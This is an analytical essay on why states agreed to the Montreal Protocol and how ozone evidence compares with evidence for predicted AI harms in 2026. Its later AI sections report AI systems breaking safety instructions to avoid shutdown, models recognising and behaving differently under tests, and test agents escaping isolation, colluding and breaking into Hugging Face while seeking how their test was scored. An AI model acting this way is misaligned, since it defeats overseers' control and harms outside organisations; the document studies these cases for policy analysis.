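Compliance is harder to check for HFC-23, a particularly potent gas that forms as a by-product in chemical plants. The atmosphere contains more of it than countries' reported emissions can explain. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily. They could not agree on terms for new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, or on stronger measures against illegal trade.

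## Why states agreed: the competing explanations tested

Scholars have explained the Montreal Protocol in at least four ways. Some credit the forecasts and the scientists behind them. Others point to the shock of the ozone hole, the national interest of the United States, or the commercial interest of the companies that made CFCs. All four sound plausible once we know that governments signed. In *CFCs and Other Ozone Depleting Substances*, Mitchell (1995) gave students the harder task of working out when theory would have predicted success, using a timeline of the negotiations with the dates removed.

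The dates provide a similar test of each explanation.

| Supposed main cause | What the record should then show |
|---|---|
| Forecasts and trusted scientists | Governments do more when forecasts worsen and experts agree, even before anyone measures a loss |
| The ozone hole | Positions change after May 1985, and delegates or companies show signs of having the hole in mind |
| National self-interest | Countries with the most to gain and least to lose push hardest, and act alone where that pays |
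| Producers' profits | Companies support limits once they have substitutes to sell, and their governments follow |

### Forecasts and the people who made them

Benedick called science the "indispensable element" in the treaty's success. He argued that governments with seemingly irreconcilable positions could agree only after scientists from many countries had given them a common body of data and analysis. The political scientist Peter Haas turned this idea into a theory in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), drawing on more than 35 interviews and on files from UNEP and the State Department. He argued that an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials, had pushed governments towards controls. By influencing the United States and DuPont, the network changed the circumstances in which other governments and companies decided, so it did not have to convince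 everyone.

The record supports part of this explanation. Governments lost interest as forecasts of ozone loss fell in the early 1980s. In *International Regime Formation*, a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with officials, Rowlands quotes Reagan's first EPA chief, Anne Gorsuch, calling the ozone theory "highly controversial". In early 1985 two Belgian scientists said the threat was distant enough to allow time for more research, which strengthened the EC's opposition to an aerosol ban. Then the international assessment predicted larger losses. Within a year the American industry coalition had accepted a limit on CFC growth and the US government had decided to seek deep cuts.

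However, the size of the forecast loss cannot have been the main reason states agreed. Governments restricted mainly spray cans in the late 1970s, when the forecasts were highest, and agreed to halve CFCs in 1987, when the predicted loss was much smaller. Haas's version explains this better than the forecasts alone do, because scientists had gained standing with governments even as they lowered their estimates.

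His version has a different weakness. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists Benedick and Negroponte as members of the network, along with Rowland, Molina and Watson. If the officials who shaped the American position belonged to the network, the claim that it influenced that position is partly true by definition. A better test is whether scientists persuaded people outside the network, and the evidence for that is mixed. In October 1984 both sides had heard the same scientific briefing and drawn opposite conclusions. But Rowlands reports speculation, based partly on an interview with a British environment official, that growing agreement among scientists later made EC negotiators more open to regulation.

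Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, rejects the idea that policy followed once scientists agreed. He points out that perhaps the most important report on long-term ozone loss, by the Ozone Trends Panel, appeared in 1988, after the treaty. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, mistakenly counts that report among the findings that helped bring about the Protocol. Rowlands also dates scientific consensus on the cause of ozone loss to after the treaty, in March 1988. But by 1986 most of the scientists advising governments agreed on the narrower point that continued growth in CFCs would eventually thin the ozone layer, and governments needed no broader agreement to decide whether to limit that growth.

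### The ozone hole in the background

Benedick has maintained that the ozone hole played no part in the talks. He told the Senate that most scientists had considered it an anomaly at the time, because it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. Militello (2019) agrees in *The Battle of Montreal* that its effect on the negotiations was negligible.

Others think the ozone hole influenced delegates who never cited it. Litfin's *Ozone discourses* (1994) gives a central role to "knowledge brokers", people who interpret science for policymakers, and argues that the hole made their case for precaution more persuasive. Grundmann adds that it changed how people pictured the threat, from a fabric slowly wearing thin to a hole. Sunstein quotes James Maxwell and Sanford Weiner, who wrote in 1993 that the discovery "dramatically transformed the politics of the international negotiations".

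The discovery of the ozone hole cannot have started the negotiations, because governments adopted the Vienna Convention, and asked for a protocol by 1987, two months before anyone published the discovery. The discovery also didn't break the deadlock quickly. The Rome workshop met at the end of May 1986, a year after the British paper and six months after the *New York Times* printed the satellite map. The Americans still wanted aerosol controls, the Europeans still wanted a cap on production, and Rowlands quotes a description of the meeting as full of "bad temper and disagreement".

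Even so, Benedick's claim is too strong. At least two speakers raised the hole during the talks, and there is also direct evidence from industry. On 16 September 1986 Richard Barnett, head of the American industry coalition, announced that the coalition would accept a limit on growth. According to Rowlands, he cited NASA's recent estimates and the continuing mystery over Antarctica. Companies prefer to give scientific reasons for what they do, and Rowlands notes that many people doubted the hole had been a major factor for industry. But Barnett mentioned Antarctica when he could have justified the change with the global forecasts alone.

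A government could reasonably take the hole into account before anyone knew its cause. Suppose a minister thought there was a 20 per cent chance that CFCs were far more dangerous than the models implied, and judged such a hole four times as likely if they were. Learning of the hole should then raise that chance to 50 per cent:

(0.2 × 4) ÷ (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.5

The minister would have had no need to mention the ozone hole's influence in a speech. This makes Litfin's view hard to test, because almost any record is compatible with an unspoken influence. The delegates said almost nothing about the hole, which could mean that they followed Watson's advice to set it aside, or only that they appeared to. The treaty's numbers came from global models and bargaining, but the hole probably made some of the people involved more willing to accept them.

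### What the United States stood to gain

Sunstein's main explanation is national self-interest. Drawing on the economist Scott Barrett, he argues that the United States would have gained by complying with the treaty even if no other country did. The EPA estimated the American benefits at $1.37 trillion if the United States acted alone and $3.58 trillion if other countries joined in, at a cost of $21 billion either way.

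If those figures were right, the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by refusing to cut, whatever the others do, although all of them would do better if everyone cut. If the benefits of different countries' cuts simply add up, other countries' cuts were worth about $2.2 trillion to Americans. The United States could gain that much by doing nothing, or about $3.55 trillion after costs by also making cuts.

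It still had good reason to want a treaty, because the benefit of acting alone would fade as other countries' emissions grew. Sunstein cites these projections of ozone loss:

| Policy | Loss by 2050 | Loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7% | 50% |
| The United States alone follows the Protocol | 10.4% | 49% |
| International agreement | 1.9% | 1.2% |

The United States stopped at its 1978 spray-can ban and let total CFC use rise again. If acting alone was so beneficial, it should have gone further. Sunstein writes that the United States had essentially complied with the Protocol before the Protocol existed, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in CFC use.

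The order of events also counts against the view that the United States based its decision on a calculation of costs and benefits. The State Department issued its instructions in November 1986, but the Council of Economic Advisers did not send the White House its cost-benefit analysis until May 1987. The economists helped to defend a position that officials had already taken. Sunstein partly allows for this by arguing that many people had an informal sense of the costs and benefits, because skin cancer is easy to picture and shoppers had given up spray cans without much hardship.

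*Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a Volokh Conspiracy post responding to Sunstein's paper, objects more broadly that national policy does not always follow a country's total costs and benefits. In the cabinet dispute of June 1987, for example, the White House science office opposed any scheduled cut even after the economists had reported their figures.

The self-interest explanation also depends on the forecasts. It can explain why a government responded to them, but nobody could have known that Americans would gain from controls without first predicting how much ozone would disappear and how many cancers would follow.

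In 1994 the political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta proposed a way to test whether self-interest explained countries' positions. They sorted countries by how vulnerable they were to the damage and how much controls would cost them. They predicted that vulnerable countries with low costs would push for a treaty, and that countries with high costs and little to fear would resist one. Vulnerable countries with high costs would fall between supporting and resisting a treaty, and countries with low vulnerability and low costs would stand aside.

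States' positions in 1987 mostly fit this explanation. Canada, the Nordic countries and New Zealand wanted deep cuts. They had many fair-skinned people and none of the leading CFC producers, and models predicted larger ozone losses far from the equator, where these countries lie. Britain was similarly exposed but exported CFCs, and it resisted deep cuts. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the talks that ozone was a "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution". Sunstein notes that skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens people with light skin, so many poorer countries had less to gain from preventing it.

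This approach explains much less well when positions changed. Britain's latitude did not change between 1985, when the EC offered only a cap on factory capacity, and March 1987, when EC ministers accepted a cut in production. Proof that chlorine caused the hole cannot explain the change either, because it came a year later. The proposal, however, had changed. At Leesburg the discussion moved from banning particular uses to limiting the total, and Rowlands reports that this delighted the Europeans, who still had cheap cuts to make in spray cans. The American threat of trade restrictions was also new.

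### Profits from substitutes

Kenneth Oye and James Maxwell argued in the mid-1990s that environmental rules succeed most easily when they benefit the companies they regulate. Limits on CFCs would spread the costs over millions of customers, while the gains would go to the few firms able to make replacements. The head of DuPont's Freon division spoke of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market", according to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, but that was in 1988, after governments had adopted the treaty.

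Before the treaty, companies had few CFC substitutes to sell. ICI spent £5 million on alternatives in the 1970s and patented some of the technology for HFC-134a, then stopped when the threat of regulation receded. Its chief executive later told a parliamentary committee that carrying on would have meant working in "a complete commercial vacuum". DuPont's programme also lapsed between 1981 and 1986. Falkner reports that even in 1988 the trade press did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a before 1993.

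Litfin described a chicken-and-egg problem in which companies would not develop substitutes without regulation, and many people thought governments could not regulate without substitutes. Early in 1986 DuPont weakened the argument against regulating first by admitting it could make substitutes if it had enough incentive. This gave officials who wanted controls a reason to think a treaty would bring substitutes to market, even though none was ready.

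Grundmann emphasises that the American companies wanted common rules after the spray-can ban had favoured their European rivals. This commercial motive fits the dates better, because the companies could want common rules before they had a finished substitute. Rowlands adds that they feared lawsuits. Cigarette makers were starting to face claims over lung cancer, and chemical companies wondered whether people with skin cancer might one day sue them.

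Producers' influence is easiest to see in Europe, where they used it against the treaty. Benedick recalled that during the talks the Americans came across an official EC instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, the French producer. If producers had decided the outcome, it would probably have been a limit on growth, or at most a freeze.

### The officials who asked for more

None of the four explanations fully accounts for the American demand in November 1986 for cuts of up to 95 per cent. Officials were relying on forecasts, since the demand came before proof of what caused the ozone hole and before the economists' comparison of costs and benefits. According to Militello, they wanted large cuts partly to offset emissions from countries that stayed out of the treaty. They also expected regulation to lead to the substitutes it needed, because they thought companies would not resume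 serious work on alternatives unless they expected CFC production to fall steeply.

Edward Parson, whose history of the treaty Sunstein quotes, considers these officials the most important cause of the 50 per cent cut. They took "an extreme negotiating position" and held it for months against opposition at home and abroad. Smith (2010), in *Climate Change Negotiations*, also credits early American leadership. Shultz appointed Benedick in the summer of 1986, so he had more than a year to get the American position through the other agencies. Smith worked in the same part of the State Department and Benedick was describing his own achievement, so both had reason to stress the role of diplomats. But Parson had no such reason, and the November demand did go far beyond what American industry or the EC wanted.

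Other scholars combine several causes. Morrisette (1989), in *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion*, cites scientific progress, public concern about skin cancer and the ozone hole, and the availability of acceptable substitutes. But few substitutes were ready for uses other than spray cans.

Rowlands treats three conditions as necessary for a lasting agreement: scientific consensus, tolerable costs at home, and fairness between rich and poor countries. In this account, determined individuals and public opinion can only speed up agreement. But governments signed the Protocol in 1987, before any of the three conditions was fully in place. Rowlands dates scientific consensus to March 1988 and tolerable costs for all industrialised countries to the middle of that year, and poorer countries did not get their fund until 1990. The theory therefore fits the phase-out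 agreed in London better than the 1987 treaty.

### If there had been no hole

A useful test of whether governments would have agreed on a protocol without the ozone hole is to imagine an atmosphere in which CFCs did only the gradual damage that the models predicted. Imagining that the British paper never appeared is not enough, because NASA's team had found the low readings independently.

Without the ozone hole, much would have stayed the same. Before the hole became public, governments had already asked for a protocol by 1987, and scientists had drafted most of the international assessment. The lawsuit against EPA did not depend on the hole, so American companies would still have expected regulation at home. Peter Usher of UNEP told Rowlands that environmental groups might have had a more important role without the hole, which suggests that he expected them to make up some of the lost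 pressure.

Even without the ozone hole, a protocol in 1987 or soon afterwards therefore seems likely. It would probably have at least limited the output of CFC-11 and CFC-12, as the EC had suggested in December 1986. It is much less certain that it would have halved CFCs. Sunstein describes the 50 per cent cut as a compromise between the 95 per cent cut sought by the United States and the freeze sought by the Europeans, so the figure depended on how firmly each side held out. The hole may have weakened European resistance or strengthened American resolve, but governments learned of it within about a year of receiving the assessment, so the effects of the hole and the assessment are very hard to separate.

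Without the ozone hole, the later agreements would have changed more. The Ozone Trends Panel would probably still have found a small loss over the northern hemisphere in 1988, but without firm proof of its cause. Scientists would not have flown the 1987 mission that showed chlorine was destroying ozone, and nobody could have argued that chlorine had to return to its old level for the hole to close. Governments might still have tightened the treaty, but they would have had much less reason to end CFC production by 1996.

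### A "remarkably particular" case

DeSombre, in *The experience of the Montreal Protocol*, calls the treaty process "remarkably particular". Scientists could resolve the uncertainty more easily than they are likely to in comparable problems. Governments could align the main producers' interests with a phase-out. The chemicals were specific and man-made, with a fairly limited range of uses. Grundmann calls ozone depletion a "tame" problem, one with a clearly identifiable solution, because success meant returning chlorine to its earlier level. He also cites Falkner's finding that five companies in four countries dominated CFC production.

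These advantages help explain why a treaty was possible. Most had existed since 1974, so they cannot explain why governments agreed in 1987 rather than earlier. Others became clear only afterwards. DeSombre points out, for example, that no substitute was readily apparent during the negotiations. The delegates could not have known how much easier their problem would prove than similar ones.

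## AI in 2026: how its predicted harms compare as evidence

People who want international limits on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have cited the Montreal Protocol since at least 2023. They cite it for several claims, and the ozone record supports some better than others.

### Who cites Montreal, and for what

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed national moratoria on advanced AI and an international body to oversee its development, and cited the phase-out of CFCs as a precedent. In its account, scientists discovered that CFCs were making a hole in the ozone layer, and governments then agreed to stop producing them. The London agreement of 1990 fits that order, but the 1987 treaty came before scientists had proved that CFCs were causing the hole. The 1987 treaty is therefore a better precedent for acting early on AI.

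The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI uses and behaviours to prohibit. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award in computing. The campaign lists the Protocol beside treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons to show that countries can cooperate against a shared danger. The ozone case supports that claim, but the claim would hold even if every forecast about AI were wrong.

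Other writers look for the conditions that made the Protocol work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives and economic arrangements that made cooperation attractive to developing countries. None of these was fully in place in 1987, so a government that treated them as requirements would wait longer than the ozone negotiators did. Josephine Schwab, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the Protocol worked because scientists gave policymakers specific, measurable indicators, and wants governments to make AI capability thresholds legally binding. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) consider a framework convention on AI followed by protocols, the same sequence used for ozone.

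Some people reject the comparison. When Dlal praised the Protocol on the same forum in September 2024, another user replied that it was "an example of an exceptionally easy problem to solve", because there were few factories and easy substitutes. That judgement relies on hindsight, since few substitutes were ready in 1987.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) makes the more serious objection that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone and more often follow a disaster such as Chernobyl. The ozone record only partly supports this, because forecasts were enough to make governments ask for a protocol but not eliminate CFCs.

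### Two assessments with some of the same authors

AI now has international scientific assessments, as ozone did by 1986. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the review, which was written for governments that had met at a summit in Bletchley, England. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated an adviser, but Bengio and colleagues had full control of the content.

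The UN General Assembly created a second body in 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and it published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its mandate is to record where scientists agree and disagree, without recommending policies or covering military uses of AI. Governments discussed the report in Geneva in July and will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University.

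The UN panel has a broader membership than the ozone assessment of 1985. Its members include two from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. However, the two AI reports are not independent. Yoshua Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other, at least three other people worked on both reports, and the panel repeatedly cites the earlier report. Agreement between them is therefore weak confirmation, as was agreement between ozone models that shared chemistry.

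The panel calls its report a "broad consensus" and adds that members need not endorse every point, but it does not say which points members rejected. It is more open about gaps in the evidence, saying that scientists cannot yet determine whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, how it will affect jobs, or how much it increases the danger of deliberately caused pandemics.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew a firmer conclusion. At the launch he told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). UN News took the headline of *'The science is here'* (2026) from his remarks welcoming the report. Mostafa Tolba had similarly gone beyond his scientists in 1987, when he told negotiators that the Würzburg comparison of ozone models had ended scientific disagreement.

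Guterres's advice can be right even if the science is incomplete. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which proof may arrive too late to be useful. West Germany's delegate made the same argument about CFCs in April 1987. The argument was persuasive then because scientists could already describe, step by step, how emissions would cause harm.

### What ozone science had by 1987

By September 1987, five kinds of evidence linked CFCs to future harm. The table shows how much of each kind exists for three of the most commonly predicted harms from AI.

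| Evidence for ozone by 1987 | AI-aided cyberattack | AI-aided biological attack | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed mechanism: chlorine destroys ozone | Yes: models find and exploit software flaws | In part: models supply expertise that attackers lack | In part: AI systems sometimes break instructions, but the path to lasting loss of control is uncertain |
| Measurable cause: chlorine in parts per billion | Test scores and numbers of flaws found | Developers' own ratings and studies of expertise | Behaviour in tests, which some models can recognise |
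| Models run on common scenarios | None in the UN panel's report | None in the UN panel's report | None in the UN panel's report |
| Dose–response estimate: extra skin cancers for a given ozone loss | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Monitoring network: ground stations and satellites | Incident databases, incomplete | Too few attacks to show a trend | Incident reports and developers' records |

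The ozone estimates were far from exact, and the highest American estimate of extra skin cancers was six times the lowest. Even so, that range was enough to show that a freeze on CFCs was probably worth its cost. Nobody has a comparable range for the AI harms in the table.

Economists have come closest to forecasting AI's effects under common scenarios. The UN panel describes a large survey in which economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and skilled forecasters predicted how AI would affect the American economy. The economists' median forecast for yearly growth in total factor productivity, meaning growth in output that doesn't come from extra labour or capital, was 1.2 per cent. It rose to about 2 per cent when they assumed rapid progress in AI.

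The survey also measured where the disagreement came from. The spread of forecasts has two parts:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between scenario averages

Suppose two equally likely scenarios have average forecasts of 1 and 2 per cent, and individual forecasts within each have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The variance is 4 within scenarios and 0.25 between them, so 94 per cent of the disagreement would remain even if everyone knew which scenario was coming. The panel reports that most of the real disagreement was also within scenarios.

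For the modellers at Würzburg, the largest uncertainty was the choice of emissions scenario, and governments could narrow it by limiting emissions. The economists, by contrast, disagreed mainly about what effects a given amount of AI progress would have, and no limit on AI would settle that disagreement.

### Cyberattacks: the ability is clear, the damage is not

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Nobody disputes that attackers can use flaws in software, and the UN panel reports that frontier models now find such flaws on their own. One model found a flaw that had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On a test of whether models can reproduce 1,507 known flaws, the best score rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year. Criminals have also used AI to help with real attacks.

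These results measure ability, and the same ability helps defenders. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser in 2025. With the help of advanced models, it fixed 423 in April 2026. The jump is a sign of danger because attackers could have found the same bugs, but fixing them made Firefox safer.

AI could make software more or less secure, depending on how quickly companies fix flaws, much as the ozone forecasts of 1984 depended on methane. The average number of known but unfixed flaws is the number found each month multiplied by the average months needed to fix one. If people find 25 a month and take two months to fix each, 50 are open on average. If AI raises the number found to 400 a month, about 93 are open when fixes take a week and 40 when they take three days.

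Monitoring could help settle this, but it is patchy. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep databases of AI incidents, which can include only what somebody notices and reports. An AI company can study how people use its own models, but there is no common standard for doing so. Nobody can track how people use a model they download and run themselves. Anyone with a Dobson instrument could measure the ozone overhead, whereas governments mainly see the safety tests that AI developers choose to share.

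### Biological attacks: too few events to measure

The general mechanism by which AI could aid biological attacks is plausible and has some support. The UN panel cites studies showing that AI is lowering the expertise someone needs to develop and use an engineered disease. It adds that the extent of the risk and the conditions under which someone could cause a pandemic remain poorly understood.

Most of the available figures describe AI tools. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Fattahi's (2026) summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues, says that 23 per cent of high-performing biological AI tools could be misused. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* says that in 2025 Anthropic rated the biological risk of its newest models as medium and OpenAI rated its own as high. The developers set their own thresholds, so "high" may not mean the same thing at different companies. Ozone negotiators,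 by contrast, had a single scale for comparing chemicals.

Researchers can test whether a model helps beginners with parts of a task, but they can't safely test whether it would help someone carry out an attack. Real attacks are so rare that counting them doesn't answer the question either. If attacks happen at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−rT). Suppose the rate without AI is one in 20 years, and AI triples it. The chance of five years without an attack falls only from 78 to 47 per cent. It would take about 20 years without an attack to bring the chance at the higher rate below 5 per cent and give good evidence against that rate.

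The absence of an attack so far is weak evidence that the danger is low and no evidence that it is high, so governments have to rely far more than they did with ozone on judgement about how harm could occur.

### Loss of control: tests that models can recognise

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. The UN panel reports laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also finds that developers lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. According to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues judged in their February report that AI systems could not yet cause a full loss of control but were improving in relevant abilities.

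These findings are compatible. Experimenters have observed the behaviour on a small scale, but whether it would grow into something irreversible depends on future systems and how people use them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a research subject, so scientists are still working out how to measure it.

Some AI models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, a problem ozone scientists did not face when measuring the ozone layer. A good result may therefore mean that a model is safe, or only that it recognised the test. Repeating the same test would not show which explanation is right. Researchers are trying to find out by examining models' internal activity, which usually requires the developer's cooperation.

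One forecast will soon be testable. In 2024, experts consulted for a Google DeepMind safety study estimated when AI systems would be able to copy themselves and spread across the internet without help. Their median estimate was 2027, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Even if they prove right, this would show only that systems have the ability, not how often they would use it or how much harm would follow.

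### The search for AI's equivalent of chlorine

AI companies have begun to look for a common measure like the ozone-depleting potential that negotiators used in 1987. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

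Their suggested yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who has also signed the call for red lines. It is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

The text contains N tokens, which are words or parts of words, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

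Perplexity has the advantage of being a continuous measure that anyone with access to a model's probabilities can calculate. It also avoids a problem with ordinary tests, which stop distinguishing between models once they all score close to 100 per cent.

Comparing perplexity across companies' models still takes care, because the models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 8, while another splits it into 200 tokens and has a perplexity of 12. The first needs 250 × log₂ 8 = 750 bits to encode the passage, and the second needs 200 × log₂ 12, or about 717. The second model predicts the passage better despite its worse perplexity. Companies could fix this by agreeing to count bits per character, but they would also need to test the models on text that none had seen in training.

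Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised deeper objections on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.

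The ozone case supports that warning, since American companies used more CFCs elsewhere after the spray-can ban. The UN panel gives another reason for caution. It argues that evaluators should test the whole system people use, including its tools, and not only the model. A company could give a model better tools without changing its perplexity.

Chlorine directly caused ozone loss, so scientists could use models to estimate the loss from a given amount of it. Even a perfect measure of AI ability would not allow a similar estimate of harm, because the same ability can be used to find software flaws for an attacker or for the company that will fix them. Perplexity is at most a sign of general ability. It might still serve as a trigger for closer checks, roughly as OpenAI proposed, but that would require agreement on where to set the limits, and so far no research connects a particular score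 with a particular danger.

### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was AI's ozone hole

In July 2026, AI agents, systems that can plan and act with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' cybersecurity skills. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

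Like the ozone hole, the break-in moved part of the debate from prediction to observation, because agents had escaped their intended limits and attacked another organisation's computers outside a laboratory. It is relevant to two of the predicted harms, cyberattack and loss of control.

Unlike the ozone hole, which no model had predicted, the break-in followed researchers' warnings that agents might break instructions and cooperate in unexpected ways. It supported those warnings and did not reveal a new mechanism. Investigators also established which agents were responsible within weeks, while scientists needed almost three years to prove what caused the hole.

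The ozone hole returned every spring, so scientists could send expeditions to test rival explanations, but the break-in was a single event at one company. It can support the view that agents are becoming hard to control, but it also fits a narrower explanation, that OpenAI had not properly isolated a dangerous test. If other companies' agents escaped from well-designed tests, that explanation would become much less likely.

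Governments have responded, but they have not agreed new binding international limits. At the UN in September, leaders called for restraint in the race towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but said practical solutions were needed. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The speeches and appeals don't show that the break-in changed any government's position, because many of the same people had wanted limits before it.

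California responded more directly by suing OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. By early December, members of the US Congress had also made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law.

It is too early to conclude that the break-in has had less effect than the ozone hole. A year after the British paper on the hole, American and European negotiators were still deadlocked. Governments adopted the Protocol 28 months after the paper, and 28 months after the break-in will be November 2028.

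## AI in 2026: interests, costs and points of control

In 1987, governments weighed the cost of controls as well as the evidence. The American estimate for the first cuts was at most $13 billion. Nobody has an equally solid estimate of what controls on frontier AI would cost.

### What a limit would cost

CFCs were a small part of the price of a refrigerator, but a limit on frontier AI would restrict the product that customers are paying for. The economist Li Gan (2026) estimates the cost of such a limit in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, using a model of a company that divides its computing power between serving customers, building stronger AI and researching safety. In the model, a regulator promises to cap the monthly chance of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control, and to let no stage of development arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot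 overtake.

The company keeps both promises by first putting all its computing power into safety research, then following its original development path. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so a company that starts a year late has four times as much. It can match the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. In one version of the model, customers get nothing for two years and lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, while the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent.

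A break-even test like the one used for CFCs gives a similar result. If these danger figures have only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and there is otherwise no danger, the policy lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.67 percentage points (1 per cent of 67). It is then worthwhile if a catastrophe would be more than about 19 times (0.13 ÷ 0.0067) as bad as losing five years of AI services. A permanent loss of control could easily be that bad.

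The inputs are much weaker than in 1987, however, when economists could use measured chemistry and cancer rates. Gan took the 75 per cent figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as an illustration.

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces danger. In the model, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous without it, so research must halve the danger 5.8 times. At the assumed rate, that takes about 17 months of work on safety alone. Development can last at most 30 months, which is 18 months at full speed plus the 12 months of delay. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no policy could keep both promises.

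### Whether safer AI could be a substitute

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* cites the switch from CFCs to HFCs as a precedent. HFC-134a could cool a refrigerator without adding chlorine to the stratosphere. An AI equivalent would do valuable work without having dangerous abilities, but the two are often hard to separate. For example, removing a model's ability to find software flaws would keep it from helping attackers, but also from helping companies fix those flaws.

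The AI that people already have is the nearest thing to a ready substitute. The MAGIC proposal would leave most current AI development alone, so customers would keep existing services but give up future improvements. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a more ambitious idea, in which researchers would extract the algorithms that a neural network has learned and prove mathematically that they meet safety requirements. This is a research agenda, whereas DuPont in 1987 was working with known chemical processes and expected substitutes to take five or six years.

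Regulation could still speed up the search for better safety methods. If companies had to show that a model was safe before releasing it, they would have more reason to develop such methods, just as CFC limits made substitutes worth developing. But while chemists could establish that HFC-134a contained no chlorine before anyone sold it, evaluators cannot yet be sure that a model is safe, partly because some models can detect when they are being tested.

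Without a substitute, countries would want to know when a limit would end. Finke notes that most proposals for limiting AI expect the limit to be temporary, and recommends a fixed period after which a new organisation sets the conditions for relaxing it. The ozone treaties offer no model for this, since none of the agreements Finke surveyed, including the Montreal Protocol, sets conditions for ending the whole treaty.

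### Rivals and the time to respond

A country that ignored a limit on AI might gain a military or economic lead that others could not recover from, which would be a stronger incentive than the hope of selling cheaper refrigerators by ignoring the CFC limits. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a pause could last between a leading country and a rival six months behind.

At first, the rival gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's advances. When the leader pauses, there is less and less to copy, so a rival that kept going would need 12 months to catch up. The leader has roughly that long to discover the cheating and restart. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years a secret programme could catch up in 5.7 months. The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring is needed to deter cheating. Below about 6.9 months, the burden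 of that monitoring outweighs the benefits of cooperation.

| Terms of the pause | How long cooperation remains worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |

The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, which is longer than any of these. The figures depend on assumptions about what each country would gain and lose, so they are better for comparing terms than for setting dates. They also leave out the security risk of letting a rival inspect a country's data centres.

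When rivals are closer, there is even less time to detect a violation. If the second country had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The Montreal Protocol could survive slow detection, as it did with the unreported CFC-11.

### Few developers and even fewer chipmakers

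About twenty companies reported most of the world's CFC production, and the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) cites a count of 15 makers of ozone-depleting chemicals. Frontier AI is at least as concentrated. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and that single runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, a sum few companies can pay.

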